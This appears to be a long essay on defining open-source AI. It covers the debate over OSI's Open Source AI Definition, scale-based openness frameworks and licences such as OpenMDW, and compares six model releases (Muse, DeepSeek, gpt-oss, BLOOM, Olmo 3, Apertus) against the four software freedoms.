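Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, had not changed his mind a year after the release. In *Avoid OSAID* (2025), he told FOSS Force that the definition was supposed to reduce openwashing, the practice of calling a release open when it lacks what the term requires. He said openwashing was still the problem and most AI vendors had not accepted OSI's authority. The think tank Open Future is more hopeful. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), it takes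 Meta's public disagreement with OSAID as a sign that the definition puts pressure on companies. That pressure has had limited results, since Meta released only the weights of Muse Glimmer in 2026.

Perens also thinks that people can apply the original definition to AI and don't need a new one. OSI answers that the original definition requires the preferred form for modification, and that nobody had a clear idea what this was for an AI system. OSI is right that the question needed an answer, but it could have published guidance on the original definition instead of writing a second definition.

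Perens also objects that an AI system that remembers conversations makes its users contributors, who would have to publish what they tell it. This seems mistaken for systems that store these memories separately from the weights, because the conversations are then like letters written in a free word processor, which their writers don't have to publish.

Schneier called the definition "terrible" because it allows secret training data. OSI can reply that a developer must disclose what the data is and where it came from, even when outsiders can't read the data itself. Johnston makes a similar complaint about Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. OpenAI released the code and weights under the MIT licence but neither the training data nor the code that prepared it. He says that people can use and share Whisper but can do little to study or modify it, and that OSI wants to approve exactly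 this kind of model. His description of Whisper supports the case for requiring developers to release training data, but Whisper would fail version 1.0, which requires the data preparation code and a complete description of the data.

OSI also cites the history of the GNU Project, which let free programs depend on proprietary system libraries (the shared code that comes with an operating system) because this produced more free programs. A critic in the forum thread *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* replies that people can run the text editor Emacs on Apple's proprietary system and check what it does. A model's behaviour depends much more closely on its training data than a text editor's does on system libraries.

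The engineer Tom Callaway, quoted in a reader's comment on LWN, argues that if the definition makes data optional, "we devalue the meaning of 'open source' in all other contexts". OSI has kept its AI and software definitions separate, so a program still has to come with its complete source code to qualify as open source. But companies could cite the exception for AI when they want a similar one for their software.

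### Too strict, too binary or outside OSI's job

Some critics think OSAID asks for too much. Their best evidence, included in Maffulli's presentation, is that people have made thousands of new versions of Llama without its training code or data processing code. These versions show that fine-tuning works, but not that people could make the deeper changes that require retraining. OSI's chair, Tracy Hinds, told Gall (*The Open Source AI Definition*, 2024) that asking only for weights and architecture was a legitimate approach, but not the best one for collaboration and innovation.

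Meta's objection is broader. A spokesperson quoted in OODA Loop's *Open Source AI Must Reveal Its Training Data Per New OSI Definition* said that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions don't cover the complexity of today's models. This may be true, but Llama's licence failed the older definition too.

Other critics objected that OSAID classifies a model only as open source or not. In a reply to Johnston, Shuji Sado, who has promoted open source in Japan since 1998, said it seemed unfair for a model with published datasets to carry the same label as one that disclosed only the minimum. He favoured two labels, though he later endorsed version 1.0. Another contributor also favoured two labels, and described a model based on satellite images that anyone could download free from a government server but that the developer could not redistribute.

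Open Future also thinks that a tiered standard would have been the easiest solution. Failing that, it would have kept "open source" for systems with open data and given a different name to those that meet OSAID. Maffulli answers that open source is a threshold. Linux and BSD, another family of operating systems, have very different licences, but both are open source because both meet the minimum. A single threshold is easier to write into a law or a contract, though it gives developers who meet it no reason to publish more.

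Amanda Brock of OpenUK doubts that OSI should have attempted a definition. She told Gall that AI is a shifting market with many parts, and that software and data raise different legal problems. She would define the components separately, and only where existing definitions leave a gap. Hinds replied that an AI system is neither software nor data, so it needs its own treatment.

### Testing "a substantially equivalent system"

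The compromise assumes that a good description of the training data can partly substitute for the data itself. OSI compares such a description to a recipe that lists all the ingredients, where the cook bought them and how to prepare the dish. In an earlier draft, the skilled person could use "the same or similar data". Version 1.0 omits those words and doesn't specify how closely the new system must match the original, or on what tests. OSI explains "skilled person" just as generally, as anyone with the knowledge, experience and competence for the task.

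Suppose the second hospital follows the first one's description, trains a model on its own patients' scans, and finds that this model misses more tumours than the first. The description may have left out something important, the second hospital's patients may be older, or its staff may have made a mistake. With the original scans, the staff could repeat the training and find out which explanation was right. An academic who replied to Johnston describes the same problem in research. If somebody improves the training code but has to use different data, nobody can tell whether the new code or the new data made the model better.

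It is also unclear who would check whether a system meets the definition. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) says in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that validation will be "community-led, open and public", like its review of licences. But its FAQ says it will review only legal documents, not individual systems. That leaves developers to vouch for their own releases and outsiders to dispute them. A full test would require retraining the model, which would cost about $2.26 million for Olmo 3 32B Instruct, even with all the data. Most reviewers can only check whether the documents exist, as the volunteers did in 2024.

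Johnston wrote in 2024 that apparently no practitioner had tried to show that the definition protects all four freedoms. In the forum thread *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, a critic asked for a demonstration that training from the data and training from a description "produce the same model weights". That standard is too strict, because the definition requires an equivalent system, not an identical one.

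A fairer test came in 2023, before the definition existed. The company Together used the description in Meta's report on the first Llama model to build a similar dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens. Researchers at Berkeley then trained models on this dataset that performed about as well as Meta's on most of the tests they ran. So a description of the training data can be enough to produce a model with a similar score when most of the sources are public. It may not be enough for someone who wants to know why the original model makes a particular mistake, because two models with the same score can make different mistakes.

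The critic who asked for matching weights also objects to OSI's suggestion that users remove the non-public data and retrain, arguing that nobody can remove data from a dataset they don't have. The objection is only partly right, because a user can leave out all the patient records by training on everything else. But a user who suspects that the hospital mislabelled 200 of its scans can't find those scans, correct them and keep the rest.

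### The 2026 salons

OSI has always presented version 1.0 as a first step. In January 2025, Maffulli called it "a conversation starter" and proposed that OSI fix minor issues and collect major ones that year, then resolve the major ones by the last quarter of 2026. *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a session at the All Things Open conference in October 2025, was to include an update on recommendations to OSI's board for a new version.

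The Open Source Initiative next announced a series of small meetings in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). OSI scheduled the first for Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October 2026 and another for Barcelona six days later. It invited people from universities, companies, governments and civil society to discuss how the definition had worked in practice and what its future should be. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This may have helped companies speak frankly. During the original drafting, which took place in public, some companies couldn't get an official position approved in time, according to OSI's final report.

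OSI framed the salons around broad questions, not a list of amendments. The main proposals that people had already made in public would change the definition in quite different ways:

- Johnston would require training data that others can obtain, even if its licence is not open.
- Sado and others would add a second label, so that releases with and without their data have different names.
- Kuhn would withdraw the definition and reissue it as recommendations.
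- Open Future wants OSI to keep revising the text, and lists the legal means of sharing weights and the use of copyleft among the unsettled questions.

OSI has said it wants to hear more from developers in biotechnology, medicine and computer vision. Their experience would help with the hospital case, for which the 2024 validation provided no evidence.

A stricter data rule would disqualify some systems that now count as open source, as Kuhn predicted. Brock thinks that even the prospect of revision makes the definition less useful, because lawmakers see a risk in adopting a text that may change. Maffulli had hoped to resolve the major issues by the fourth quarter of 2026. In November of that year, two years after the release, the Open Source Initiative still listed version 1.0 on its website.

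## Openness as a scale instead of a yes-or-no test

Some critics of OSAID wanted two labels instead of one. Other researchers would rate each part of a release separately, so a model could count as open in its weights but closed in its training data. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) calls the idea that openness is a spectrum a central insight of recent research, and cites a study that found 98 distinct concepts of openness across fields. Defenders of a yes-or-no test think a scale gives developers credit they have not earned.

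### Why one label may hide too much

In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts to discuss what "open" should mean for AI. The resulting paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and each of these into smaller parts. It treats licensing, documentation and safeguards as attributes that any part may have. Whether people can download the weights is therefore a separate question from what the licence allows them to do.

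They also distinguish a model from the system around it. A company could build a chatbot on a fully open model and add a secret moderation filter. Its users could study the model but still not find out why the chatbot refused a request.

François and colleagues deliberately give no list of requirements in *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, the version of their work published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. Co-author Mark Surman explains in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that they wanted to give developers and regulators a common vocabulary for weighing trade-offs case by case, not to prescribe one correct level of openness.

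Some parts of a release are harder to publish than others. Once a developer has trained a model, uploading the weights is easy, but writing thorough documentation takes serious work. The parts also differ legally, because a developer usually owns its training code but not the web pages used for training.

Most importantly, different people need different parts of a release. A clinic that wants to keep patients' questions on its own computers needs the weights. A researcher who wants to check a developer's published test scores also needs the exact prompts, because even spacing and punctuation can greatly affect a model's performance, as Basdevant and colleagues note. Someone studying hate speech in training data needs the data. None of them can tell from the label "open source" whether a release includes the part they need, unless everyone agrees on what the label requires.

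### The Model Openness Framework

Researchers at the Linux Foundation and elsewhere developed *The Model Openness Framework*, which sorts its 17 components into three classes. Class III is the lowest, and each higher class includes everything in the one below.

| Class | Required parts | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card, data card (a summary of the training data) | People can use, fine-tune and share the model |
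| II, Open Tooling | Class III, plus code for training, running and testing the model, the test data, and supporting libraries | People can also check the developer's test results |
| I, Open Science | Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, data preparation code and intermediate checkpoints | People can also try to reproduce the model and study how it developed |

The framework treats only completeness as a matter of degree. Each component either has an open licence or does not, and a release that restricts how its weights may be used gets no class, however much else it contains. For this reason, Basdevant and colleagues list the framework among the yes-or-no approaches.

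The framework uses classes instead of a calculated score so that a developer in Class III can see exactly what to publish to reach Class II. But the rules allow a developer to qualify for a lower class by removing a component that lacks an open licence. A developer whose training code is licensed only for noncommercial use could apparently reach Class III by withdrawing that code, which would leave users with less.

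The classes also don't match the standards of OSI or the FSF. OSAID requires the data preparation code, which the framework requires only in Class I, so a Class II release can fail OSAID. Class I, the top class, requires the raw training data but accepts it under any licence or none, so a Class I model can fail the FSF's test, which requires that users be free to republish the data.

### Scores and levels of access

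An index gives a release points for each part and adds them up. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, score text generators on 14 dimensions in three groups:

- **Availability:** the source code, the training data and weights of the base model, and the training data and weights from fine-tuning.
- **Documentation:** the code's documentation, a description of the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a data sheet.
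- **Access:** a software package, an API (an interface through which other programs can use the model) and the licence.

Each dimension scores *x* = 1 if it is open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed. The total score is the sum of *w* · *x* over all 14 dimensions, where *w* is the dimension's importance. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse set every *w* to 1 for simplicity, but they suggest giving training data a higher *w* when it matters most. They link every judgement to public evidence, so outsiders can dispute it. They applied the method to 40 text generators and found that the developers of roughly the bottom third had released little besides the model weights.

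The choice of *w* can change the ranking. Suppose developer A uses a restrictive licence and publishes both sets of weights, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card, a software package and an API, but no data or code. Developer B uses an open licence and publishes the code, both sets of training data and both sets of weights, but no documentation, package or API. If every dimension counts equally, A scores 7 and B scores 6, even though only B's users can retrain the model from its original data. If the two data dimensions count double, B scores 8 and A still scores 7.

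The index has since grown into the European Open Source AI Index, which has 15 features. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) compare openness to press freedom, which also has several components and comes in degrees. The index still needs cut-offs. Under its criteria, a developer can satisfactorily disclose training data by listing the sources, giving the exact mixture, explaining the filtering or publishing the whole dataset. Any one of these is enough, but they would not be equally useful to someone who wants to retrain the model.

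*Openness Index Methodology*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes another index. It combines the availability of weights with the transparency of data and methods, and accounts for limits that a model inherits from the one it builds on.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead arranges releases on a single ladder of access:

1. Outsiders can't interact with the model at all.
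2. People can use it only through a particular application, such as a chatbot.
3. Developers can send it requests from their own programs.
4. They can also fine-tune it, but only through the company's service.
5. Anyone can download the weights.
6. Anyone can download the weights, data and code, but the licence restricts their use.
7. Anyone can download all of these, with no use restrictions.

The ladder is easy to understand, and it highlights the step from level 4 to level 5, after which the developer can no longer recall the model. But it combines the number of parts released with the terms of the licence, and these can vary separately. Level 5 includes Llama 4, which has a restrictive licence, and would also include a model whose weights were under Apache 2.0.

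The frameworks can rank the same two releases in opposite orders. Suppose release X provides its architecture and weights under open licences, along with all the documents required for Class III, but no training code or data. Release Y provides the same documents plus the training code and data, but its licence forbids some uses of the weights.

| Framework | Release X | Release Y |
|---|---|---|
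| Model Openness Framework | Class III | No class |
| Safety Report's ladder | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's index | Lower score | Higher score |
| OSAID | Fails | Fails |
| FSF's preliminary criteria | Nonfree | Nonfree |

Y scores higher on the index because it gains three points for its code and data and can lose at most one for its licence. A company planning a use that Y's licence forbids would choose X, while a historian studying the training data would choose Y. A scale that reports each part separately helps both, but a single total or level hides the difference.

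*Beyond the Binary* uses tiers to recommend how openly a model should be released, rather than to rate existing releases. It proposes that developers base that decision on the model's demonstrated safety.

### One licence for every part

A developer who publishes many parts also has to license them. *The Model Openness Framework* calls for a software licence on the code, and recommends an open data licence for the weights and a Creative Commons licence for the documents. It cites a study in which about 65% of models on Hugging Face had no licence.

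In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) reports that academics who wanted to adopt the framework struggled to work out which licence applied to which part, and asked for one licence that could cover everything. The Linux Foundation responded with OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights), and Dolan submitted version 1.1 to OSI for approval in August 2026.

OpenMDW lets people use all the materials in a release without restriction under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. Users therefore don't have to know which of these laws, if any, covers a file of weights. Anyone who redistributes the materials has to keep the licence and the existing notices, but the licence imposes no conditions on what the model generates. Nvidia has adopted version 1.1 for 19 models.

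TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that the OpenMDW licence sets the rights in whatever the developer chooses to share. It does not make a release more complete, and a developer could apply it to the weights alone. Users are also responsible for clearing any rights that other people hold in the materials, such as the copyright in novels included in a dataset.

Version 1.1 also has a clause that resembles one in Meta's Llama licence, so the objection to Meta's clause applies here too. Users lose their rights if they file a lawsuit claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued them first. The clause in version 1.0 covered only patents, and Dolan attributes the revision to feedback from corporate legal teams.

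### Freedoms as thresholds

The GNU Project accepts that some nonfree programs fall further short than others, but considers them all equally unethical. Even someone who doesn't share that moral judgement can see why strengths elsewhere don't make up for a missing freedom. If a licence forbids medical use, a hospital can't use the model to treat patients, however good the model card is. A program that lacks any one of the freedoms doesn't meet the definition, even if it provides all the others.

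*There are no "Degrees of Open"* argues that qualities such as good documentation and a large community are worth having but don't make a program any freer. The database program SQLite has few contributors and no public roadmap, while a global foundation runs Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers. Both are open source because they give users the same freedoms.

In the OSI forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a contributor speaking for OSI recalls that companies have claimed degrees of openness for decades, including Microsoft with its Shared Source Initiative in the early 2000s. The contributor objects that a formal scale helps companies make such claims, since almost every release can be called open to some degree. The contributor suggests adding a column to Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's table to show whether each system passes OSAID.

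Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think a yes-or-no test is easier to exploit than a scale. In the same forum thread, they warn that a licence and its definition form "a single pressure point" for corporate lobbyists. In their paper, they compare this to fair trade coffee, a grassroots movement whose standards weakened after multinational companies joined.

Both sides have identified a real risk. Lobbyists can defeat a threshold by getting it lowered, and developers can raise a score by publishing the parts that are easiest to release. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predict that companies will push for the easiest dimensions to count most. A scale would then move the lobbying from the definition to the values of *w*, which set how much each dimension counts. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse publish every judgement separately, which at least lets readers see what a high score leaves out.

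Even the yes-or-no test for free software depends on some judgements of degree. The GNU Project requires a program to give users the freedoms "adequately", and accepts packaging rules that don't substantively limit the release of modified versions. Somebody has to decide how much inconvenience is too much, and people can reasonably disagree about borderline cases.

### What counts as openwashing

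Both sides say they want to prevent openwashing, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. The broadest useful definition is calling a release open or open source when it lacks what that term requires. Some researchers also include a purpose in the definition. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes companies that market systems as open to influence regulators and consumers while withholding key parts. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse likewise call openwashing a strategy for gaining a reputation for openness while avoiding scrutiny.

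*The Model Openness Framework* attributes some of the false labels to confusion. Many developers don't realise that open-source licences were written for ordinary code, and some put Apache 2.0 on models they have fine-tuned from others with restrictive licences. Whether the mislabelling is accidental or deliberate, it misleads the next user, who may build a product on the model and then discover that the original licence forbids it.

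I think the definition should therefore leave out intent. Outsiders can check whether a release contains its training code, but they can rarely find out what its developer was thinking. Intent still affects how much blame the developer deserves, and a developer who keeps the label after somebody has pointed out the mistake can no longer claim to be confused.

An accusation of openwashing also has to specify a standard. A medical model that withholds patient records can meet OSI's definition of open source (OSAID) but not Schneier's, because he considers training data to be source code. A developer who advertises "open weights" and lets everyone download them has made a true claim, even if the licence restricts their use.

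Dingemanse (2025) criticises the company Proton for advertising that its assistant Lumo has "fully open source" code and is based on open-source models, without identifying those models. Readers can't check a claim about a model without knowing which model it is. Even if the code were fully open source, saying so could mislead customers about the system as a whole. Specifying which part is open would prevent much of this confusion, and a scale provides the terms to do that.

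### Whether the two views conflict

A scale can describe how open a release is while a yes-or-no test determines whether it may be called open source. Stefano Maffulli apparently saw no contradiction between the two, since he led OSI while it drafted its yes-or-no definition and also co-wrote the 2024 paper from the Columbia meeting. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that European funders require projects to meet OSAID and reward those that go further under the Model Openness Framework. Funders would have to check the two separately, because a Class II release without its data preparation code would fail OSAID.

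Several named categories, each with its own threshold, can also partly serve as a scale. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady, the analyst who criticised Llama 2's licence, sorted 68 models into categories in May 2026. Of the 40 that were not closed, none qualified as open source AI, but half were "open weights" and half "weights available". A single test for open source would have put all 40 in the same group.

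The two views conflict when someone uses a model's position on the scale as a reason to grant it the name. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* accepts that the line may need clarifying for new technology, but opposes replacing it with gradients. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse want regulators to consider many dimensions before they treat a model as open. Regulators could also set a minimum for each dimension, so that good documentation could not make up for missing data. They would then have to decide whether a detailed description of the training data meets the minimum, a question that already divides OSI from its critics.

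## Six model releases tested against the four freedoms

The six releases are Meta's Muse Spark Open, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, OpenAI's gpt-oss, BigScience's BLOOM, Ai2's Olmo 3, and Apertus, which EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built. People commonly describe all six as open in some sense. Two appear to meet OSAID, but none clearly meets the FSF's preliminary criteria.

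In the table, users have a freedom in full if the terms permit it and the release includes what they need to exercise it. "Part" means that something is missing or that conditions apply, in which case the GNU Project would say users don't have the freedom at all. Neither the FSF nor the Open Source Initiative (OSI) certifies individual models, so most of these verdicts come from comparing each release with the two organizations' published texts. One exception is Olmo, which the OSI calls open source AI.

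| Release | 0: run | 1: study and change | 2: share copies | 3: share changed versions | FSF's criteria | OSAID | Common usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | Part | Part | Part | Part | Nonfree | Fails | Open-weight |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | Full | Part | Full | Part | Nonfree | Fails | Open source |
| gpt-oss | Probably full | Part | Full | Part | Nonfree | Fails | Open-weight |
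| BLOOM | Part | Nearly full | Part | Part | Nonfree | Fails, but only on its licence | Open-access |
| Olmo 3 | Full | Full | Full for the model, doubtful for the data | Full for the model, doubtful for the data | Probably nonfree | Passes | Fully open |
| Apertus | Full | Full | Full for the model, doubtful for the data | Full for the model, doubtful for the data | Probably nonfree | Probably passes | Fully open |

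### Meta's return to restrictions

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August 2026. Willison (2026) welcomed its "clean Apache 2.0 license" in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, and Hugging Face announced it as "open source". Unlike Llama's users, Glimmer's users have freedoms 0 and 2 in full. But Meta released neither the training data nor the training code, so Glimmer would get the same verdicts as DeepSeek's model.

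Glimmer's missing data is harder to replace because Meta distilled the model from a larger Muse model, which means it trained Glimmer to imitate the larger one. Anyone repeating the process would need the larger model or a saved copy of its output, as well as whatever ordinary text Meta used.

Two months later, Meta went back to writing its own license terms. On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, under the new Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the license as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

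Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gives a less flattering account. Products built on Muse Spark Open must display "Built with Muse". A company that makes more than $20 million a month across its entire business needs a separate licence from Meta to deploy the model. Every user must accept an acceptable use policy. All these conditions also apply to the model's outputs and to models derived from it. Lambert, who has worked on Ai2's Olmo models and so has some stake in the comparison, thinks it is therefore unclear whether people can safely train other models on those outputs.

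By this account, the revenue threshold affects far more companies than Llama 4's limit of 700 million users did. It works out at $240 million a year, which many hospital groups and supermarket chains exceed. The licence allows internal research and applications, so a large hospital group could use the model to summarise its own records, but it would apparently need Meta's agreement to put the model into an app for patients.

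Hosting income may explain why Meta used Apache 2.0 for Glimmer and this licence for Muse Spark Open. Lambert notes that other developers have set revenue thresholds to collect a share of what hosting companies earn by selling access to their models. Many people can run Glimmer themselves because it is small, so there is less hosting income to share. Muse Spark Open is harder to run at home. Its weights take up 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and Meta's suggested desktop set-up is two Apple computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most users will presumably rent access from a host. If competition pushed Meta towards Apache 2.0, it has so far done so only for a model with little hosting income at stake.

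Lambert also expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious breaches. He says almost nobody complied with similar labelling rules in the past. Users would then have more freedom in practice, but they would depend on Meta choosing not to enforce its terms fully, and a company with cautious lawyers would not benefit.

Meta did release some code. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), it includes software that speeds up the model on graphics chips, and a public training library supports fine-tuning the model. This makes part of freedom 1 easier to exercise, but the release does not include the code Meta used to filter its data and train the model, which OSAID requires.

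### Permissive terms without the source

DeepSeek gives its users much better terms. DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion parameters, on 10 September, and later posted a version on Hugging Face, V4.1-Flash-1017, under the MIT licence. The licence is a few short paragraphs that let people use, change, sell and republish the work if they keep the copyright notice. It forbids no purposes and sets no revenue threshold.

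The value of those terms became clear on the day DeepSeek announced the model. The company said it was phasing out its older V4-Pro and that from 14 September its online service would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek said tests by several parties had found the new model better, faster and cheaper, but a researcher halfway through an experiment, or a company that had adjusted its prompts to V4-Pro, might still want the old one. Customers of the online service had four days' notice, while anyone with a copy of the V4-Pro weights could keep using them for as long as they liked.

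DeepSeek's release still fails the source requirement. The company published the weights and a technical report, but not the training text or training code. A user can fine-tune the model to give different answers about a historical event, but can't look up what the training text included about that event. DeepSeek nevertheless says it "open-sources" its models, and most journalists use the same term.

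The MIT licence also does not oblige DeepSeek to release its next model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy of 3 December 2026 under which a model that DeepSeek approves for its online service will need a separate approval before the company publishes the weights. Users of the existing weights keep their rights, but without the data and code they could not train a successor themselves.

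OpenAI's gpt-oss has much the same strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI released it in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, in two sizes with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The company accurately called the models "open-weight", although "oss" usually stands for open-source software. The model card describes the training data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. A skilled person couldn't build a substantially equivalent system from that description, so gpt-oss fails OSAID's data requirement. It also fails the code requirement.

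OpenAI also attached a very short usage policy to gpt-oss, in which users agree to comply with applicable law. The law already applies to them, but it includes export controls, so the policy raises the same problem as the trade-law clause in Llama's licence. If the policy is a condition, gpt-oss falls short on freedom 0. If it is only a reminder, which seems the more natural reading, the Apache licence grants that freedom in full.

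A less obvious problem with gpt-oss is that OpenAI published most of its weights in a format of about four bits each, after training the model to work well at that precision. Developers usually train a model with each weight stored in 16 bits or more, and may later round the weights so that the model fits in less memory. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. People who fine-tune gpt-oss commonly convert the weights back to 16 bits first, but this can't restore the detail that rounding removed. OpenAI also withheld the base model, so anyone who wants to build a different kind of assistant has to start from OpenAI's finished one.

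If OpenAI keeps a more precise copy for its own further training, its developers would choose to edit that copy rather than the published file. The published file would then fail the preferred-form test even for people who consider weights to be source code. Meta avoided this problem with Glimmer. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) offers rounded versions for home computers and directs users who need full precision to a separate download.

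### BLOOM's open process and restrictive licence

BLOOM fails for almost the opposite reason. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the BigScience project, which trained the model in 2022 on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code and data preparation code, and let the public follow the training run live.

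BigScience also documented the sources of its training data, a collection of about 1.6 terabytes called ROOTS. It released much of the collection to people who agreed to an ethical charter, and built a tool that searches all of it and returns short extracts. Outsiders can therefore check whether a sentence was in the data even if they can't download the document it came from. This is why BLOOM's users have nearly all of freedom 1.

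The licence, a RAIL licence much like Open RAIL-M, takes away much of what this openness would otherwise allow. Its bans apply to every copy and modified version, so it limits freedoms 2 and 3 as well as freedom 0.

A linguist who studies Basque can find out which Basque sources BLOOM learned from, but BLOOM's licence forbids a clinic from using the model to help interpret test results. The licence for DeepSeek's model permits that use, subject to medical law, but the linguist has no training sources to search.

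BigScience could meet OSI's definition far more easily than DeepSeek could. OSI's volunteers found in 2024 that BLOOM would qualify if BigScience changed only its licence, while DeepSeek would have to publish its training code and describe all its data. A new licence for BLOOM would not satisfy the FSF, though, because parts of ROOTS would still be unavailable or under restrictive terms. The change would also come too late for most practical purposes, since BLOOM is more than four years old and much smaller models now outperform it.

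### Other people's documents in Olmo and Apertus

Ai2 and the Swiss developers avoided both restrictive licences and secret data. Ai2 published Olmo 3's weights under Apache 2.0, along with its training code, checkpoints and data. On its model pages, Ai2 says it intends the model for research and education. It doesn't forbid other uses, so freedom 0 remains intact.

The Swiss developers released Apertus in September 2025, with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages, and published the weights and code under open terms. They also provided scripts that rebuild the training set from public sources. The scripts are less convenient than a finished dataset and will stop working properly if a source goes offline, but they give a skilled person much more than a description of the data would.

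When Apertus was released, people who downloaded the weights from Hugging Face had to accept a policy requiring them to indemnify the two universities against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. Apache 2.0 imposes no such duty. The policy doesn't ban any purpose, but a small charity might hesitate to take on an open-ended liability. OSAID requires "OSI-approved terms" for the weights, and OSI has not said whether adding an indemnity is compatible with those terms, so the table lists Apertus as only a probable pass.

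The harder problem for both models is that their developers didn't write the training data. Ai2 distributes its main dataset under ODC-By, an open data licence that covers rights in the database as a collection but not separate rights in its contents. If the dataset includes a food writer's recipe blog, Ai2 can license its own selection and arrangement of the pages, but it can't give users permission to publish a revised edition of the blog, as the FSF's criteria would require.

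The Swiss developers were more careful about consent. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs should not visit. The developers removed material from sites that used this file to block AI crawlers, including material collected before the block was added. They also changed the training method to skip a small share of tokens when adjusting the weights, which makes the model less likely to memorise passages word for word.

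These measures protect authors who object, but they don't make the remaining documents free. A writer who has never heard of robots.txt hasn't agreed to let anybody republish their work. Reducing memorisation limits what the model repeats, but it doesn't change the licences of the documents the model was trained on.

According to the table, DeepSeek's users have freedom 2 in full, but there is some doubt about whether Olmo's users do. That looks unfair to Ai2, whose users can share everything DeepSeek's users can and much more. The doubt arises only because Ai2 published its training data. DeepSeek's training data probably raises the same copyright questions, but its users never receive the documents, so they don't have to ask whether they may share them. A fair comparison must credit Ai2 for publishing the data as well as note the data's legal defects.

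### Whether every document must be free

Read strictly, the FSF's criteria would make a model nonfree because of one badly licensed document. Suppose a dataset has *N* documents and each has a small, independent chance *p* of lacking a free licence. The probability that all of them are free is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*).

The training data for one earlier Olmo model contains 3.2 billion documents. If only one document in a billion slipped through, *pN* would be 3.2, and the chance of a completely clean dataset would be about 4%. The dataset is also too large for anyone to confirm by hand that it is clean.

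Free operating systems face a milder version of this problem. The GNU Project's guidelines sensibly tolerate a nonfree file included by accident, as long as the distribution's developers remove it once somebody reports it. Developers of a model could apply the same rule to their dataset and delete a document within minutes. But the weights would still reflect the deleted document until somebody retrained the model, which would cost millions of dollars for a model the size of Olmo 3 32B. The FSF will have to decide whether correcting the dataset is enough. If it isn't, a free language model would hardly be possible at this scale.

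Tolerating mistakes would not make Olmo or Apertus qualify, since their developers deliberately trained them on ordinary web pages. It would help models whose developers try to use only free material. In 2025 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and its partners assembled the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and used it to train two models called Comma. Each had 7 billion parameters and performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama models of the same size, trained with similar amounts of computing power. So developers can train a usable language model on freely licensed text. But Comma is far behind the leading models of 2026, and its results don't show whether there is enough such text to catch up.

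### How common each kind of release is

The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found in May 2026 that almost 70% of the models on Hugging Face, roughly two million, had no licence at all. Unless copyright turns out not to cover weights, nobody has general permission to copy or change these models, so they would fail the four freedoms regardless of any dispute over data. Among the licensed models, RedMonk found a consistent preference for permissive licences.

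Permissive licences are more common among the most downloaded models than across Hugging Face as a whole. MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* (2026) looked at the 1,000 most downloaded models and found that 71.5% had a permissive licence, with Apache 2.0 alone accounting for 49%. These figures come from a company blog and rely on licence labels entered by uploaders, which are sometimes wrong, but mislabelling can't easily explain such a large difference. Many of the site's unlicensed models are probably experiments that their makers never expected anyone else to use.

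Fewer popular models disclose their training data than carry a permissive licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the study led by Shayne Longpre, attributed 39% of downloads in 2025 to models with disclosed data. That figure is a rough ceiling on the share of downloads from models that could have met OSAID. The true share must be lower, perhaps much lower, because the definition also requires training code, suitable terms and a complete description of the data.

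The fall in disclosure since 2022 coincided with a change in whose models people use. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year, the largest share of any country. If most of them, like DeepSeek's, have permissive licences but withhold their data, their popularity would help explain why permissive licences can be common while disclosure falls. It can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Meta withhold their data too.

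O'Grady's own count is even lower, with no model qualifying as open source AI. OSI says Olmo does qualify, so he either left it out or applied a stricter test. His result is better evidence about the models companies usually consider than about all available models.

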